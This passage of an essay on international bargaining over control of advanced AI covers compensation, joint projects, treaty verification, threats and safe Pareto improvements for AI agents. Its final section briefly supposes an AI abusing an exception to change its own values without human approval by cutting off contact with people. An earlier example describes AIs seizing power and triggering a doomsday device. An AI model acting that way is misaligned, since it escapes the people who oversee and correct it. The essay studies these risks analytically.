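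The winner could avoid this problem by compensating the loser in advance with something that would be hard to take back. Money in a bank the winner controlled would not qualify. Advanced chips on the loser's territory would be harder to recover, but they would also strengthen a rival that might still hope to overtake the winner.

### When an offer of money backfires

Payment can also make a dispute worse if the loser considers what it is giving up sacred. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* with 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, all of whom opposed the compromises in question. Some, including 46% of the settlers, also refused to trade away the disputed land or right however much their people would gain. The researchers called this group moral absolutists.

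Each participant saw one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one experiment, the basic version asked settlers to accept Israel's withdrawal from 99% of the West Bank. The second version added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. In the third, Palestinians would instead give up their claim to a right of return, which they held sacred. This concession was symbolic, because Israel would not take in any refugees under the basic deal either.

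The money softened opposition among settlers who did not consider the land sacred. Among the absolutists, who did, it increased anger and support for violent resistance. Palestinian absolutists reacted the same way to material offers. In some experiments the extra incentive was a life of peace and prosperity instead of money, and that backfired too.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. They cut by 75% the odds that absolutist settlers would express intense support for violence. They also nearly halved the odds of intense anger in the sample of Palestinian students and of joy at a suicide attack in the sample of Palestinian refugees. If 30% of a group had reacted in one of these ways, halving the odds would lower that to about 18%. The concessions did not make participants noticeably more confident that the deals would succeed, so greater trust probably does not explain the softer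 reactions.

People were reacting to hypothetical deals, and someone can be less angry about a deal but still reject it. There is also evidence that practical benefits can help. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* (2025) found that both the Israeli and Palestinian publics preferred 55 of 256 possible agreements to the existing situation. The most popular included freedom of movement and prisoner releases, but also recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. These samples represented whole populations, so they may be less informative about the people most likely to resist a deal.

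Technology can become sacred too. *Sacred Conflicts* (The Dish, 2012) quotes Atran reporting the same backfire effect over Iran's right to nuclear capability, which had no religious meaning at first. A government or public that came to see a national AI programme as a mark of independence might likewise be insulted by a cash offer to abandon it.

The leading state could begin by recognising its rival as an equal and giving up a principle of its own, such as a claim to permanent leadership in AI. It could then offer practical benefits separately, without presenting them as a reward for surrender. These steps would do little for a country with good reason to expect an attack. That country would still need protection that the winner could not take away.

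## Shared control, mutual limits and resources that are hard to destroy

Two kinds of agreement could prevent any country from dominating its rivals. The rivals could govern one AI project together, or they could agree that none of them will build a decisive system.

Shared control or a mutual limit can succeed where a lottery fails, because neither produces a loser with a reason to destroy the resource. Two parties with an *L* of 2 will not agree to any lottery, but both would accept one of these agreements if they preferred it to destruction.

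How much a party dreads losing still matters if its rival might cheat. Suppose the party values destruction at 0, losing at −*L* and an agreement that holds at *v*, and sees a chance *q* that its rival will secretly break out and win. The agreement is then worth (1 − *q*)*v* − *qL*, which is better than destruction only if *q* is below *v*/(*v* + *L*).

| Loss weight | Highest risk of a breakout, mutual limit worth 0.3 | Highest risk of a breakout, joint project worth 0.6 |
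| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 38% | 55% |
| 2 | 13% | 23% |
| 5 | 6% | 11% |

The parties with the most to fear from losing therefore need the most reliable inspections.

### Whose aims a shared AI would serve

Partners in a joint AI project have to decide what the AI should do when they want different things. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) studies this problem for two players, such as rival nations, who build one machine to act for both.

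Critch showed that when two players who share a machine have different goals and also disagree about how the world works, giving each player's goals a fixed weight can leave both worse off than necessary. Under the best policies, the machine evaluates each player's interests using that player's own beliefs, and over time gives more priority to the player whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes.

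For example, suppose A thinks the machine has an 80% chance of observing a certain result, while B puts the chance at 20%. They start with equal weights and, in effect, bet on the result. If it appears, the weights become 80 to 20 in A's favour, and if it does not, they become 20 to 80. Each player expects an average weight of 68%, so both prefer this to a fixed 50%.

The bet can make the partnership unstable later. If A wins three such bets in a row, its weight rises above 98%, and B has almost lost control. B may then prefer to wreck the project if its *L* is positive. The partners could guarantee each other a minimum weight, but they would give up some of the gain from the bet.

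Critch also assumes that each player knows exactly what the other believes. Rival governments rarely do, and they might misstate their beliefs to get better terms. His results are an early step towards making deals over a shared machine easier to negotiate. If the partners cannot agree on what the machine should do, he expects them to use separate machines that may compete.

### How a veto can become a means of sabotage

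A veto protects a partner better than a minimum weight does, because the partner can stop the AI before it acts against them. But the partner can also block anything else the AI tries to do. In the parliament of Poland–Lithuania, any deputy could end a session and cancel the laws it had passed. Foreign powers, including Russia, bribed deputies to do this to keep the country weak.

A partner can profit from a veto without using it. Suppose a joint project produces 100 a year, and both partners get nothing if it stops. Under Nash's bargaining theory, they split the 100 equally. If A has its own system that would earn 30 during a stoppage, A can demand 65. Each partner therefore has a reason to keep a separate project in reserve, even though the joint project was supposed to replace them.

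Removing the veto would create a different danger, because waiting for both partners to agree could take too long when an AI is going wrong and has to be stopped. One possible compromise is to let either partner pause the system but require both to agree before deleting it. Each pause could end after a fixed time unless an independent panel extended it. A hostile partner could still call one pause after another. Limiting the number of pauses would prevent that, but might leave people unable to stop the AI in a real emergency.

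### A limit on what anyone may build

Under a mutual limit, rivals don't have to agree on what a decisive AI should do, because nobody builds one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would restrict the scale of AI training, track advanced chips and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using safe, current AI applications.

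The ban would also cover research that makes the agreement harder to verify, presumably including ways to train powerful systems on a few scattered chips that inspectors might never find.

The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and Abecassis work, argues that the agreement could work without every country, because a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could detect and deter projects elsewhere. That is plausible for countries that have to import their chips. But such a coalition would not help if the United States or China broke the agreement, because forcing either to comply could start the war that the agreement was meant to prevent.

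MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the proposal begins with the view that building superintelligence with present methods will most likely cause a catastrophe. A government that agreed would have little reason to cheat, since it would expect to ruin itself along with everyone else. But governments that think they could control such an AI would have much more to gain by cheating, and the limit has to restrain them too.

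In the July 2026 version, Scher and colleagues judged that their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments put it into effect today. They added that advances in AI could make it less effective and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

### What inspectors would have to check

Arms inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. A Cold War treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by the pattern of neutrons coming from their warheads. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) use this example to point out that no comparable measurement can reveal in advance whether an AI system will cause harm.

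In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look almost identical, and an inspection thorough enough to tell them apart would expose commercial and military secrets. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can visit a power station without learning much about a country's army.

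Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect attempts to control AI itself to fail. They propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to set common standards, such as separate hardware that would let rivals recognise military AI. This might make an arms race less secretive, but it would not stop one side from gaining a decisive lead.

MIRI's proposal avoids part of their objection because it would limit all large training runs, so inspectors would not need to know whether a run had a military purpose. Counting chips also reveals less than reading a developer's code. But inspectors would still have to confirm what the declared chips were computing and search for undeclared ones. The preamble to a related proposal, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, acknowledges that the treaty's stability depends on being able to verify that every party complies.

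Limits on AI may become harder to verify with time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that more efficient algorithms and distributed training will eventually make large data centres unnecessary for advancing AI. A limit based on tracking big clusters of chips would then miss some of the projects it was meant to stop. Governments that wait for a crisis before agreeing to a limit may no longer be able to verify it.

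### The Manchester Compact

The latest proposal from a government is much less ambitious than MIRI's. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
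- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham's core principle is that humans must always retain control over AI systems, but it does not settle which humans should be in charge. A government could follow it and still use AI to dominate its rivals. The guardrails also include no cap on training and no shared ownership, so they would give a frightened state little protection against losing control to another state.

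They might still help rivals reach a stronger agreement later, because incident reports and outside checks would give governments some experience of verification. Burnham has offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

Even this modest plan depends on the two leading AI powers. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek article on a Politico report, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable.

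### Making AI resources harder to destroy

States can also protect their AI resources without waiting for an agreement. In their AGI Rideout strategy, Frelinger and Mueller of RAND advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. They want the country to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, and to keep its options open in a world with advanced AI. The strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down.

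Their model is the Cold War, when the superpowers' nuclear rivalry became more stable. Mazarr bases a similar proposal on the same history. He argues that peace lasted because neither side could escape retaliation by striking first, whereas Mutual Assured AI Malfunction makes first strikes a policy.

Karl Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues describes the main ways a state can protect its facilities. It can intercept attacks, hide or disguise the facilities, strengthen them, or duplicate them so that no single loss is crippling. If an attack on one site works 90% of the time, separate attacks on ten sites will destroy all ten only 35% of the time. MIRI's essay on sabotage adds that a cyberattack on varied hardware run by different organisations would probably cause only a delay, because operators could notice it and cut the power.

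These measures are often expensive, and a state has to pay for most of them before it knows whether anyone will attack. They may also slow its own AI research. Protecting only some sites may achieve little, because an attacker can choose the others. Ten data centres may depend on the same power grid, and every extra copy of a model gives thieves another place to steal it from.

The effect of backups also depends on who owns them. In the earlier example based on Nash's 1953 theory, B could threaten an attack that would take 48 from A and 12 from B, which raised B's share of a deal by 18. If A has backups that halve its loss, the threat raises B's share by only 6. If B has the backups instead, and they halve its own loss, the threat raises its share by 21.

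### Protecting the means of retaliation

To make a losing state feel safe, it may be more useful to protect its nuclear forces than its data centres. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates when a nuclear first strike would be worthwhile. Let *π* be the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *I* the cost of launching it, and *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails. The attacker's gain from success must then be at least

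(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*

If *I* is 10 and *D* is 100, a strike with a 50% chance of success is worthwhile only if the gain is at least 120. If better protection reduces the chance of success to 10%, the required gain rises to 1,000.

The paper argues that no such threat restrains a race to AGI, because the winner would be too dominant for the loser to retaliate. James Fearon, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks nuclear weapons would still protect the loser. A state could use decoys, move its launchers unpredictably and keep critical systems off networks. Even a rival with AGI could not be confident of destroying all of that state's nuclear weapons, so invading would still be too dangerous.

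If Fearon is right, a nuclear state could lose the race and still be safe from conquest, so its *L* should be lower. Nuclear deterrence might be the protection the losing side needs, because it would not depend on the winner's promises. But it would not protect a country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally.

The protection might also fail to keep up with AI. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. If an AI found a new way to track submarines during that time, the country that owns them could be exposed for years. Fearon's argument is strongest where cheap changes, such as new patrol routes, are enough.

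### When protection brings an attack forward

Protecting one side's AI project weakens the other side's ability to stop it. If the other side was relying on the threat of sabotage, it may attack before the protection is ready.

Suppose China values a continued balance of power at 0.8, American domination at 0.3 and war at 0. It thinks there is a 50% chance that an American project will lead to domination, and expects to know in a year. Sabotage would stop a dangerous project 80% of the time, and any attack carries a 20% risk of war.

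| When the project is well protected | Value to China of attacking now | Value to China of waiting | What China does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 0.60 | 0.68 | Waits |
| From next year | 0.60 | 0.56 | Attacks now |
| Already | 0.48 | 0.56 | Waits |

In the last two rows, protection cuts the success rate of sabotage to 20%. The danger arises while China can see the protection coming but can still attack an exposed project. The United States would therefore be safer if it protected its projects early, before China had much reason to fear them.

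Mueller recognises that a state cannot maximise both protection and reassurance. He also points out that most protective measures add little offensive power, so they should alarm a rival less than new weapons would. But harmless defences will not reassure a rival that fears the project they protect. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous critique of the Rideout strategy, warns that Beijing could see American hardening as preparation for a technological monopoly.

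Concealment could also provoke a mistaken attack. *Against racing to AGI* describes a hypothetical state that wrongly believes its rival is training its most advanced AI in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work. The state might fire missiles at the wrong building, risking nuclear war without stopping the training. Thick walls and spare equipment are safer in this respect because they protect a project without misleading anyone about its location.

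### Requiring several people to authorise destruction

Hardening a chip factory against missiles does not stop its owner from blowing it up, but requiring several people to authorise demolition makes this less likely. This rule would be most useful against a leader who faces prison or dismissal after a defeat, because the others who have to agree may not share that fear.

The American armed forces use a two-person rule so that nobody can gain access to a nuclear weapon alone. But the rule does not restrain the president, who can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent. A similar rule for a data centre would stop a rogue engineer, but it would restrain the leader only if the leader also needed someone's approval.

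Who shares control matters more than how many people share it, because officials who all owe their jobs to the leader may approve anything. Dividing authority between people who answer to different institutions, such as a government, a company and a court, would be safer. Subordinates have often obstructed demolition orders, but a formal rule would let them refuse without breaking the law.

A government that relies on the threat to deter an invasion will not want such a rule, because it makes the threat less believable. McKinney and Harris proposed the opposite for Taiwan, an automatic mechanism. The rule is easier to accept as part of a settlement, when both sides want to reassure each other that neither will destroy what they have agreed to share.

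### Refusing to reward threats

A state can also try to make threats unprofitable by never giving in to them. Suppose it can end a threat by conceding something worth 10, while refusing carries a 30% chance of losing 50, an average loss of 15. Conceding to this one threat loses less on average. But if the concession encourages another party to make the same demand, and the state concedes again, it loses 20 in total. Refusing the first demand would have been better if that had discouraged the second.

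A state's refusal to give in to a threat is most credible when it expects many similar threats and future threateners will learn how it responded. Refusing then protects its reputation, which is worth more than the immediate stake. A contest for lasting control of AI may happen only once, so a state would have little reason to accept ruin to protect its reputation.

A law can make refusal more credible by taking the decision away from people under pressure. In 1991 Italy began freezing the assets of kidnap victims' families so that they could not pay ransoms. Kidnappings fell, though they had already been falling for years, and some families may have avoided the law by not telling the police.

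A policy of refusal can discourage bluffers, but not a party that really would rather destroy the resource than lose control of it. In the earlier bluffing example, bluffers would stop making threats if rivals always resisted, but the 5% of parties whose threats were genuine would still carry them out.

Whether the policy is still worthwhile depends on how much the rival could lose. Suppose an encounter without a threat is worth 1 to the rival, yielding is worth 0, and it loses 4 if a genuine threat is carried out. Always refusing is then worth 0.75 on average. If the loss is 99 instead, always refusing is worth −4 on average, and the rival does better by always yielding, even though everyone would then threaten it.

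### The evidence from kidnappings

Kidnappings provide some of the best evidence on whether refusing concessions prevents threats. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers*, compared groups of countries by how often they gave in. They estimated that terrorists' successes in negotiations led to between 64% and 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013.

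*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (Mellon, Bergen and Sterman, 2017) examined 1,185 Westerners kidnapped since 2001 and reached a less favourable view of refusal. Among hostages held by jihadist groups, 81% of those from the European Union went free, compared with 25% of Americans, whose government refused to pay. Yet kidnappers did not seem to take citizens of paying countries disproportionately often.

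Both findings could be correct. Kidnappers often seize whichever foreigner they can reach and learn the person's nationality later. Ransoms from some governments can therefore make kidnapping more profitable and endanger even the citizens of countries that never pay. A country that refuses alone accepts the added risk to its own hostages but gets only part of the benefit. The comparison of survival rates is also imperfect, because some groups killed Americans for propaganda and might have done so whatever Washington offered.

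In a contest over AI, refusal would likewise work better as a joint policy, because if one company or government rewards a threat to wreck data centres, others may face the same threat. But a country that refuses and loses its most important AI resource may have nothing comparable left to protect, whereas a country that loses a hostage can keep to its policy and hope to deter the next kidnapping.

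A state can refuse to reward threats and still reduce the fear behind some of them. It could offer every rival the same safety guarantees and share of AI's benefits, whether or not the rival has made a threat. A frightened government would then have less reason to choose destruction, and a bluffer would gain nothing by pretending to be frightened. The state would have to make the offer early, because an offer made just after a threat would look like a reward.

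## Bargaining procedures that limit the damage from threats

Refusing to reward threats will not stop all of them, and some will end in destruction. Several researchers have therefore looked for ways to make a failed negotiation less destructive. But a party with less to fear from a clash has less reason to yield, so its rival would lose bargaining power and would probably reject such a change.

### A war that only the delegates fear

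In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a delegate, who either demands the desert or yields it. If both delegates demand it and send armies, they fight a devastating war.

The countries could agree to send no armies, but tell their delegates to treat a clash of demands as if it were war. The countries could make this matter by tying the delegates' pay to the scores in the third column.

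| What the delegates do | Payoffs with armies | Scores in the delegates' new instructions | What the countries really get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The delegates face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. Only the result of a clash changes, and each country's payoff when one happens rises by 4. The average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1 if each delegate demands the desert a quarter of the time, and from −3 to 1 if both always demand it. The countries can tell that the change cannot hurt them without knowing how likely a clash is.

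A safe Pareto improvement is a change of this kind, which leaves every party at least as well off however the original game would have gone. Banning armies would not qualify. If the delegates used the real payoffs, a clash without armies would be worth 1 to each country, so both would always demand the desert. Aliceland would then get 1 even if Bobbesia would have yielded to its army, giving Aliceland 2. Under the new instructions, Aliceland still gets 2 in that case because Bobbesia's delegate treats a clash as being just as bad as before.

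The argument assumes that the delegates ignore any option that is worse for them than some alternative whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Human delegates might not do the second, because they would know that no war could follow and might bargain more boldly.

The instructions must also be binding and visible, and each country's instructions must take effect only if the other country gives matching ones. Otherwise one country could send its army against an unarmed rival, gaining 5 while the rival lost 5.

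The substitute for war can also be a mild loss. In the running example, two rivals who both hold out for 60 end up in a fight that leaves each with 30. They could agree that if both hold out, they will instead split the prize evenly and forfeit 5 each, leaving each with 45. Their delegates would still have to bargain as if that outcome were worth 30 to each side. If they valued it at 45, each delegate would do best to hold out for 60 whatever it expected the other to do.

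### Giving an attacker a harmless target

One party can sometimes reduce the damage without its rival's agreement by giving its agent a surrogate goal. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's list of work on the subject, *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann (2017) suggested adding a "meaningless" goal to an agent's aims as a "honeypot" for threats.

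In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob could tell the AI agent that decides for him, in advance, to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead and is as likely to get her way as with the advertising threat. If the agent refuses and she carries out the new threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

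Alice has no reason yet to prefer the harmless threat. Bob could make his agent slightly less likely to give in to the real threat, but this could backfire if Alice did not know about the surrogate goal, because she would make the real threat anyway and meet more resistance.

The agent must also care the right amount about the burned money. If it cares too little, Alice will keep threatening advertisements, and if it cares too much, Bob has given her a more effective threat than she had before. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, names private information as a main obstacle, because the parties will rarely know exactly how attractive each threat is.

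Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a model succeeded if it gave in to both equally often. Explaining the goal in a prompt worked poorly. Further training on examples worked much better, as did a procedure in which the model checks for a threat to burn money, rewrites it as the ordinary threat, and answers that version in a new conversation that does not mention surrogate goals.

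The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects. When money was about to burn but nobody had made a threat, it changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the models with further training. The experiment used models that are now several generations old, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so newer ones may do better. It did not test whether an opponent would believe in the surrogate goal and redirect its threat, which is the hardest part.

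### Programs that renegotiate

AI systems might also commit to programs that read each other's code before acting. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a program can cooperate if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defect, which makes it safe for both to cooperate. But such programs can still make incompatible demands. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two AI assistants scheduling a meeting. One side prefers slot 1 and the other slot 2, but both would rather meet in slot 3 than not at all. If each program accepts only its side's preferred slot, no meeting takes place.

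A renegotiation program adds a step for when the original demands clash. Each program proposes a replacement that is better for both sides, and they adopt it if the proposals match. Otherwise they act as they would have without this step. For instance, the assistants could both propose slot 3 without softening their original demands.

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example closer to mutual destruction, in which two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands 50% and the other 80%, and a clash would lead the second to trigger a doomsday device. With renegotiation programs, both would still try to seize power after a clash, but the second would not trigger the device.

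DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a party expects to do at least as well with a renegotiation program as without one, provided it is certain that others will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate. They also describe a version in which each program proposes a set of outcomes. Under similar assumptions, this version secures each party at least the payoff it would get from its worst efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no party could do better without another doing worse.

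In a contest for sole control, the worst efficient outcome for a party is that its rival takes control, which is worth −*L*. A party with an *L* of −0.5 is therefore guaranteed at least 0.5, which is better than the 0 it would get from destruction. A party with an *L* of 2 is guaranteed only −2, which is worse than destruction, so the guarantee doesn't help it. The programs might still find a third outcome that both sides prefer to destruction, but the theorem does not ensure this.

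Renegotiation could also encourage larger demands, since a party has less reason to limit its demands if it expects a clash to be mild. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects parties to take part only if doing so does not give their rivals an incentive to demand more. How they would check that is still an open question.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

It is hard to prove what a delegate fears or which program an AI is running. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) therefore study promises that others can check by watching what the parties do. In their example, two countries dispute part of a sea route that melting ice has opened. Each can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making a diplomatic announcement. If both send their navies, they fight a war, and each gets a payoff of −10.

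The countries can instead play a "token game". Each writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers at the same time. They then carry out the outcome they agreed in advance for that pair of words, using a public random draw if necessary. The agreement turns every payoff *v* in the original dispute into 0.6*v* + 2.

| What the countries write | Original payoffs | Payoffs in the token game |
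| --- | --- | --- |
| Both write "announcement" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Only the first writes "navy" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both write "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

The last figure follows from the formula, although the paper's table lists −5.5. The gains come partly from arrangements that neither country would risk alone, such as letting one navy control the whole route.

A clash of papers must still harm the countries, because they are now playing for themselves. They could produce the −4 by tossing a coin between war and joint control, so that a clash would lead to war half the time instead of always. But if the coin landed on war, both would prefer to ignore it. If they expected to do so, they would no longer fear a clash, and the token game would not have the same structure as the original dispute.

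### Burning gains, making payments and selling bets

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) later added three tools to token games. Parties can promise to burn some of their own gains, pay each other, or sell a contract to an outsider. Burning gains is useful when the only way to help one side would also help the other and so change its incentives.

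The two parties sell a contract that pays its holder if their tokens clash. Suppose they share 6 in every case except a clash, which leaves each with −9. Under the contract, if their tokens clash, they carry out a harmless arrangement worth 6 in total but pay the holder 24. Each still ends up with −9, so both have as much reason as before to avoid a clash, but nothing is destroyed. A buyer who thinks each party will choose confrontation one time in six puts the chance of a clash at 1 in 36. This makes the contract worth about 0.67, which the parties receive in advance and share.

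For this to work, the buyer must have no influence over the parties' choices, and the parties must not learn the price until afterwards, since it could reveal how likely the buyer thinks a clash is.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested the other tools on 350,000 random two-player games, with three to nine options per player.

| Method | Games with a safe improvement | Games where both sides can gain | Share of those where the sides prefer different improvements |
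| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New goals for delegates | 6.4% | 6.4% | 3% |
| Token games | 9.0% | 8.0% | 39% |
| Token games with burning | 10.6% | 8.0% | 39% |
| Token games with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% | 63% |

Payments make improvements far more common, but in 33% of all games only one side can gain. The other side would lose nothing by agreeing but would have no reason to make the effort. Even when both can gain, they usually have to bargain over which improvement to use, and that negotiation could fail too.

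Random games are also a poor guide to contests over AI. The model assumes that parties can pay any amount, but no government could pay a contract holder enough to hurt itself as much as losing a war would.

### Revealing a secret on conditions

Private information can cause a war even when the parties can share it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country whose army may be stronger than its rival believes. If the rival thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers too little territory to satisfy a country that has one, and that country fights. Letting in inspectors would prove the army's strength but also reveal a weak point that the rival could attack.

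Suppose a country's weak point is equally likely to be in either of two places, and its rival would gain 5 by attacking the right one and lose 8 by attacking the wrong one. Without an inspection, the rival would lose 1.5 on average by attacking, so it holds back. After an inspection, it would know where to strike and would gain 5. The country therefore keeps the location secret, even though this may lead to war.

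The proposed solution is a commitment device that discloses the information only if the rival's device has already committed to an acceptable settlement and to leaving the weak point alone. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with such devices, any efficient settlement can be stable if it gives each party at least what it could get if the others punished it. The theorem does not determine which settlement the parties will choose.

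Inspections of AI projects raise the same problem, because a visitor who learns how advanced a project is may also learn how to sabotage it. Conditional disclosure could also help separate bluffs from genuine threats. Parties that prefer destruction would want to prove it if disclosure were safe, so a refusal would suggest a bluff. Rivals could then yield only to genuine threats. This would prevent destruction in the earlier bluffing example, but it would also reward parties for preferring destruction.

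### When a harmless substitute is not enough

A party can accept a harmless substitute for destruction if it only wants bargaining power, but not if it wants to deny its rival the resource.

Suppose a frightened government threatens to wreck a chip factory to keep its rival from taking control. If the rival has a surrogate goal, the government could threaten to burn money instead. But if the rival refused to yield, it would still get the factory. The government's payoff would then be −*L*, whereas destroying the factory would have given it 0. Surrogate goals therefore fail in the case where *L* matters most.

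Such a government needs a substitute that also keeps its rival from gaining control. The two sides could agree that if they clash, the resource will stay intact but nobody will control it. In practice, this means a mutual limit on AI, which would need the same inspections. Even two rivals with an *L* of 2 may prefer such a limit to destruction.

If a milder clash leaves each side 20 better off, a spiteful party with an *s* of 0.5 gains 10 overall, but one with an *s* of 2 loses 20. As with ordinary settlements, some division of the gain can satisfy both sides if the product of their spite weights is below 1. A purely spiteful or unforgiving agent would reject any substitute.

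Other parties don't want to carry out their threat, but need it to be frightening enough to deter. The proposal for Taiwan to demolish its chip factories if China invades depends on China's leaders fearing the loss of those factories. If they knew that an invasion would lead only to a fine, the threat would no longer deter them. Taiwan could safely accept a substitute only if China's leaders would fear it as much as losing the factories.

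The table applies this reasoning to the five motives behind threats of destruction.

| Source of the threat | A milder clash | A surrogate goal | Conditional disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fear for survival | Works if it also denies the rival control | Fails, because the rival still takes control | Can reveal the rival's plans, but not what later leaders will want |
| Spite | Works only if the spite is mild | Usually fails, because the harm is the aim | Does little |
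| Something sacred | Works only if neither side has to give up its claim | Usually fails | May show that the claim is sincere |
| A leader's private stake | Works if the leader also does better than in a real clash | Fails if only real destruction would save the leader | Does little |
| Bluff | Works | Works, though a bluffer rarely carries out a threat | Works, because refusing to disclose suggests a bluff |

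Token games and renegotiation programs belong in the second column. Token games are less suitable for a frightened party when their rules leave some chance that the rival takes control.

### What states could do without AI

Token games need only paper, a public lottery and some way to punish cheating. Courts could enforce them between companies or between factions within a company. States would have to rely mostly on reputation, which might not restrain a country about to gain a decisive lead.

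Governments could copy renegotiation programs by giving a mediator sealed proposals before talks begin. The mediator would open them only if the talks failed, and announce a result only if the proposals matched. This would not stop either side from making larger demands in the hope that failed talks would do less harm, but it would give both sides a way out that neither had to suggest during the crisis.

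The other procedures are harder for people to use. A foreign government cannot see whether a minister dreads a harmless clash, and a population cannot decide to care about a worthless object as much as it cares about its cities. Conditional disclosure is difficult because human inspectors cannot forget what they have seen. An AI inspector might report one agreed fact and then be deleted, if both sides trusted its software and hardware.

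### Keeping the options open

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but does not consider this overwhelmingly likely. An AI or its developers might rule them out by mistake, for example by rushing to make commitments before others do. The group's research agenda is to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out these improvements, to work out how to prevent this mistake and explain the danger to AI companies, and to prepare to hand over some of the research to AI assistants. Its researchers have found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.

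Timing may matter most for surrogate goals. An agent that adopts one before setting its demands has no reason to inflate them, because it will care about the threats they provoke. This depends on the agent really caring about the surrogate, since the threats it faces are otherwise harmless. If the agent instead sets its demands first and passes them to a successor with a surrogate goal, it may ask for more because it doesn't expect to suffer the consequences.

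Ordinary safety rules could also prevent an AI from adopting surrogate goals. Developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and it could not then adopt a surrogate goal if a war had killed everyone who could approve. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult people, and thinks this would add little risk. But an AI with harmful aims might abuse the exception by cutting off contact with people or presenting some other change as a surrogate goal.

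The group also acknowledges that its advice could backfire if it led AI systems to delay commitments that would have helped them cooperate. It therefore plans to focus on clear reasoning errors rather than try to change how AI systems bargain in general.
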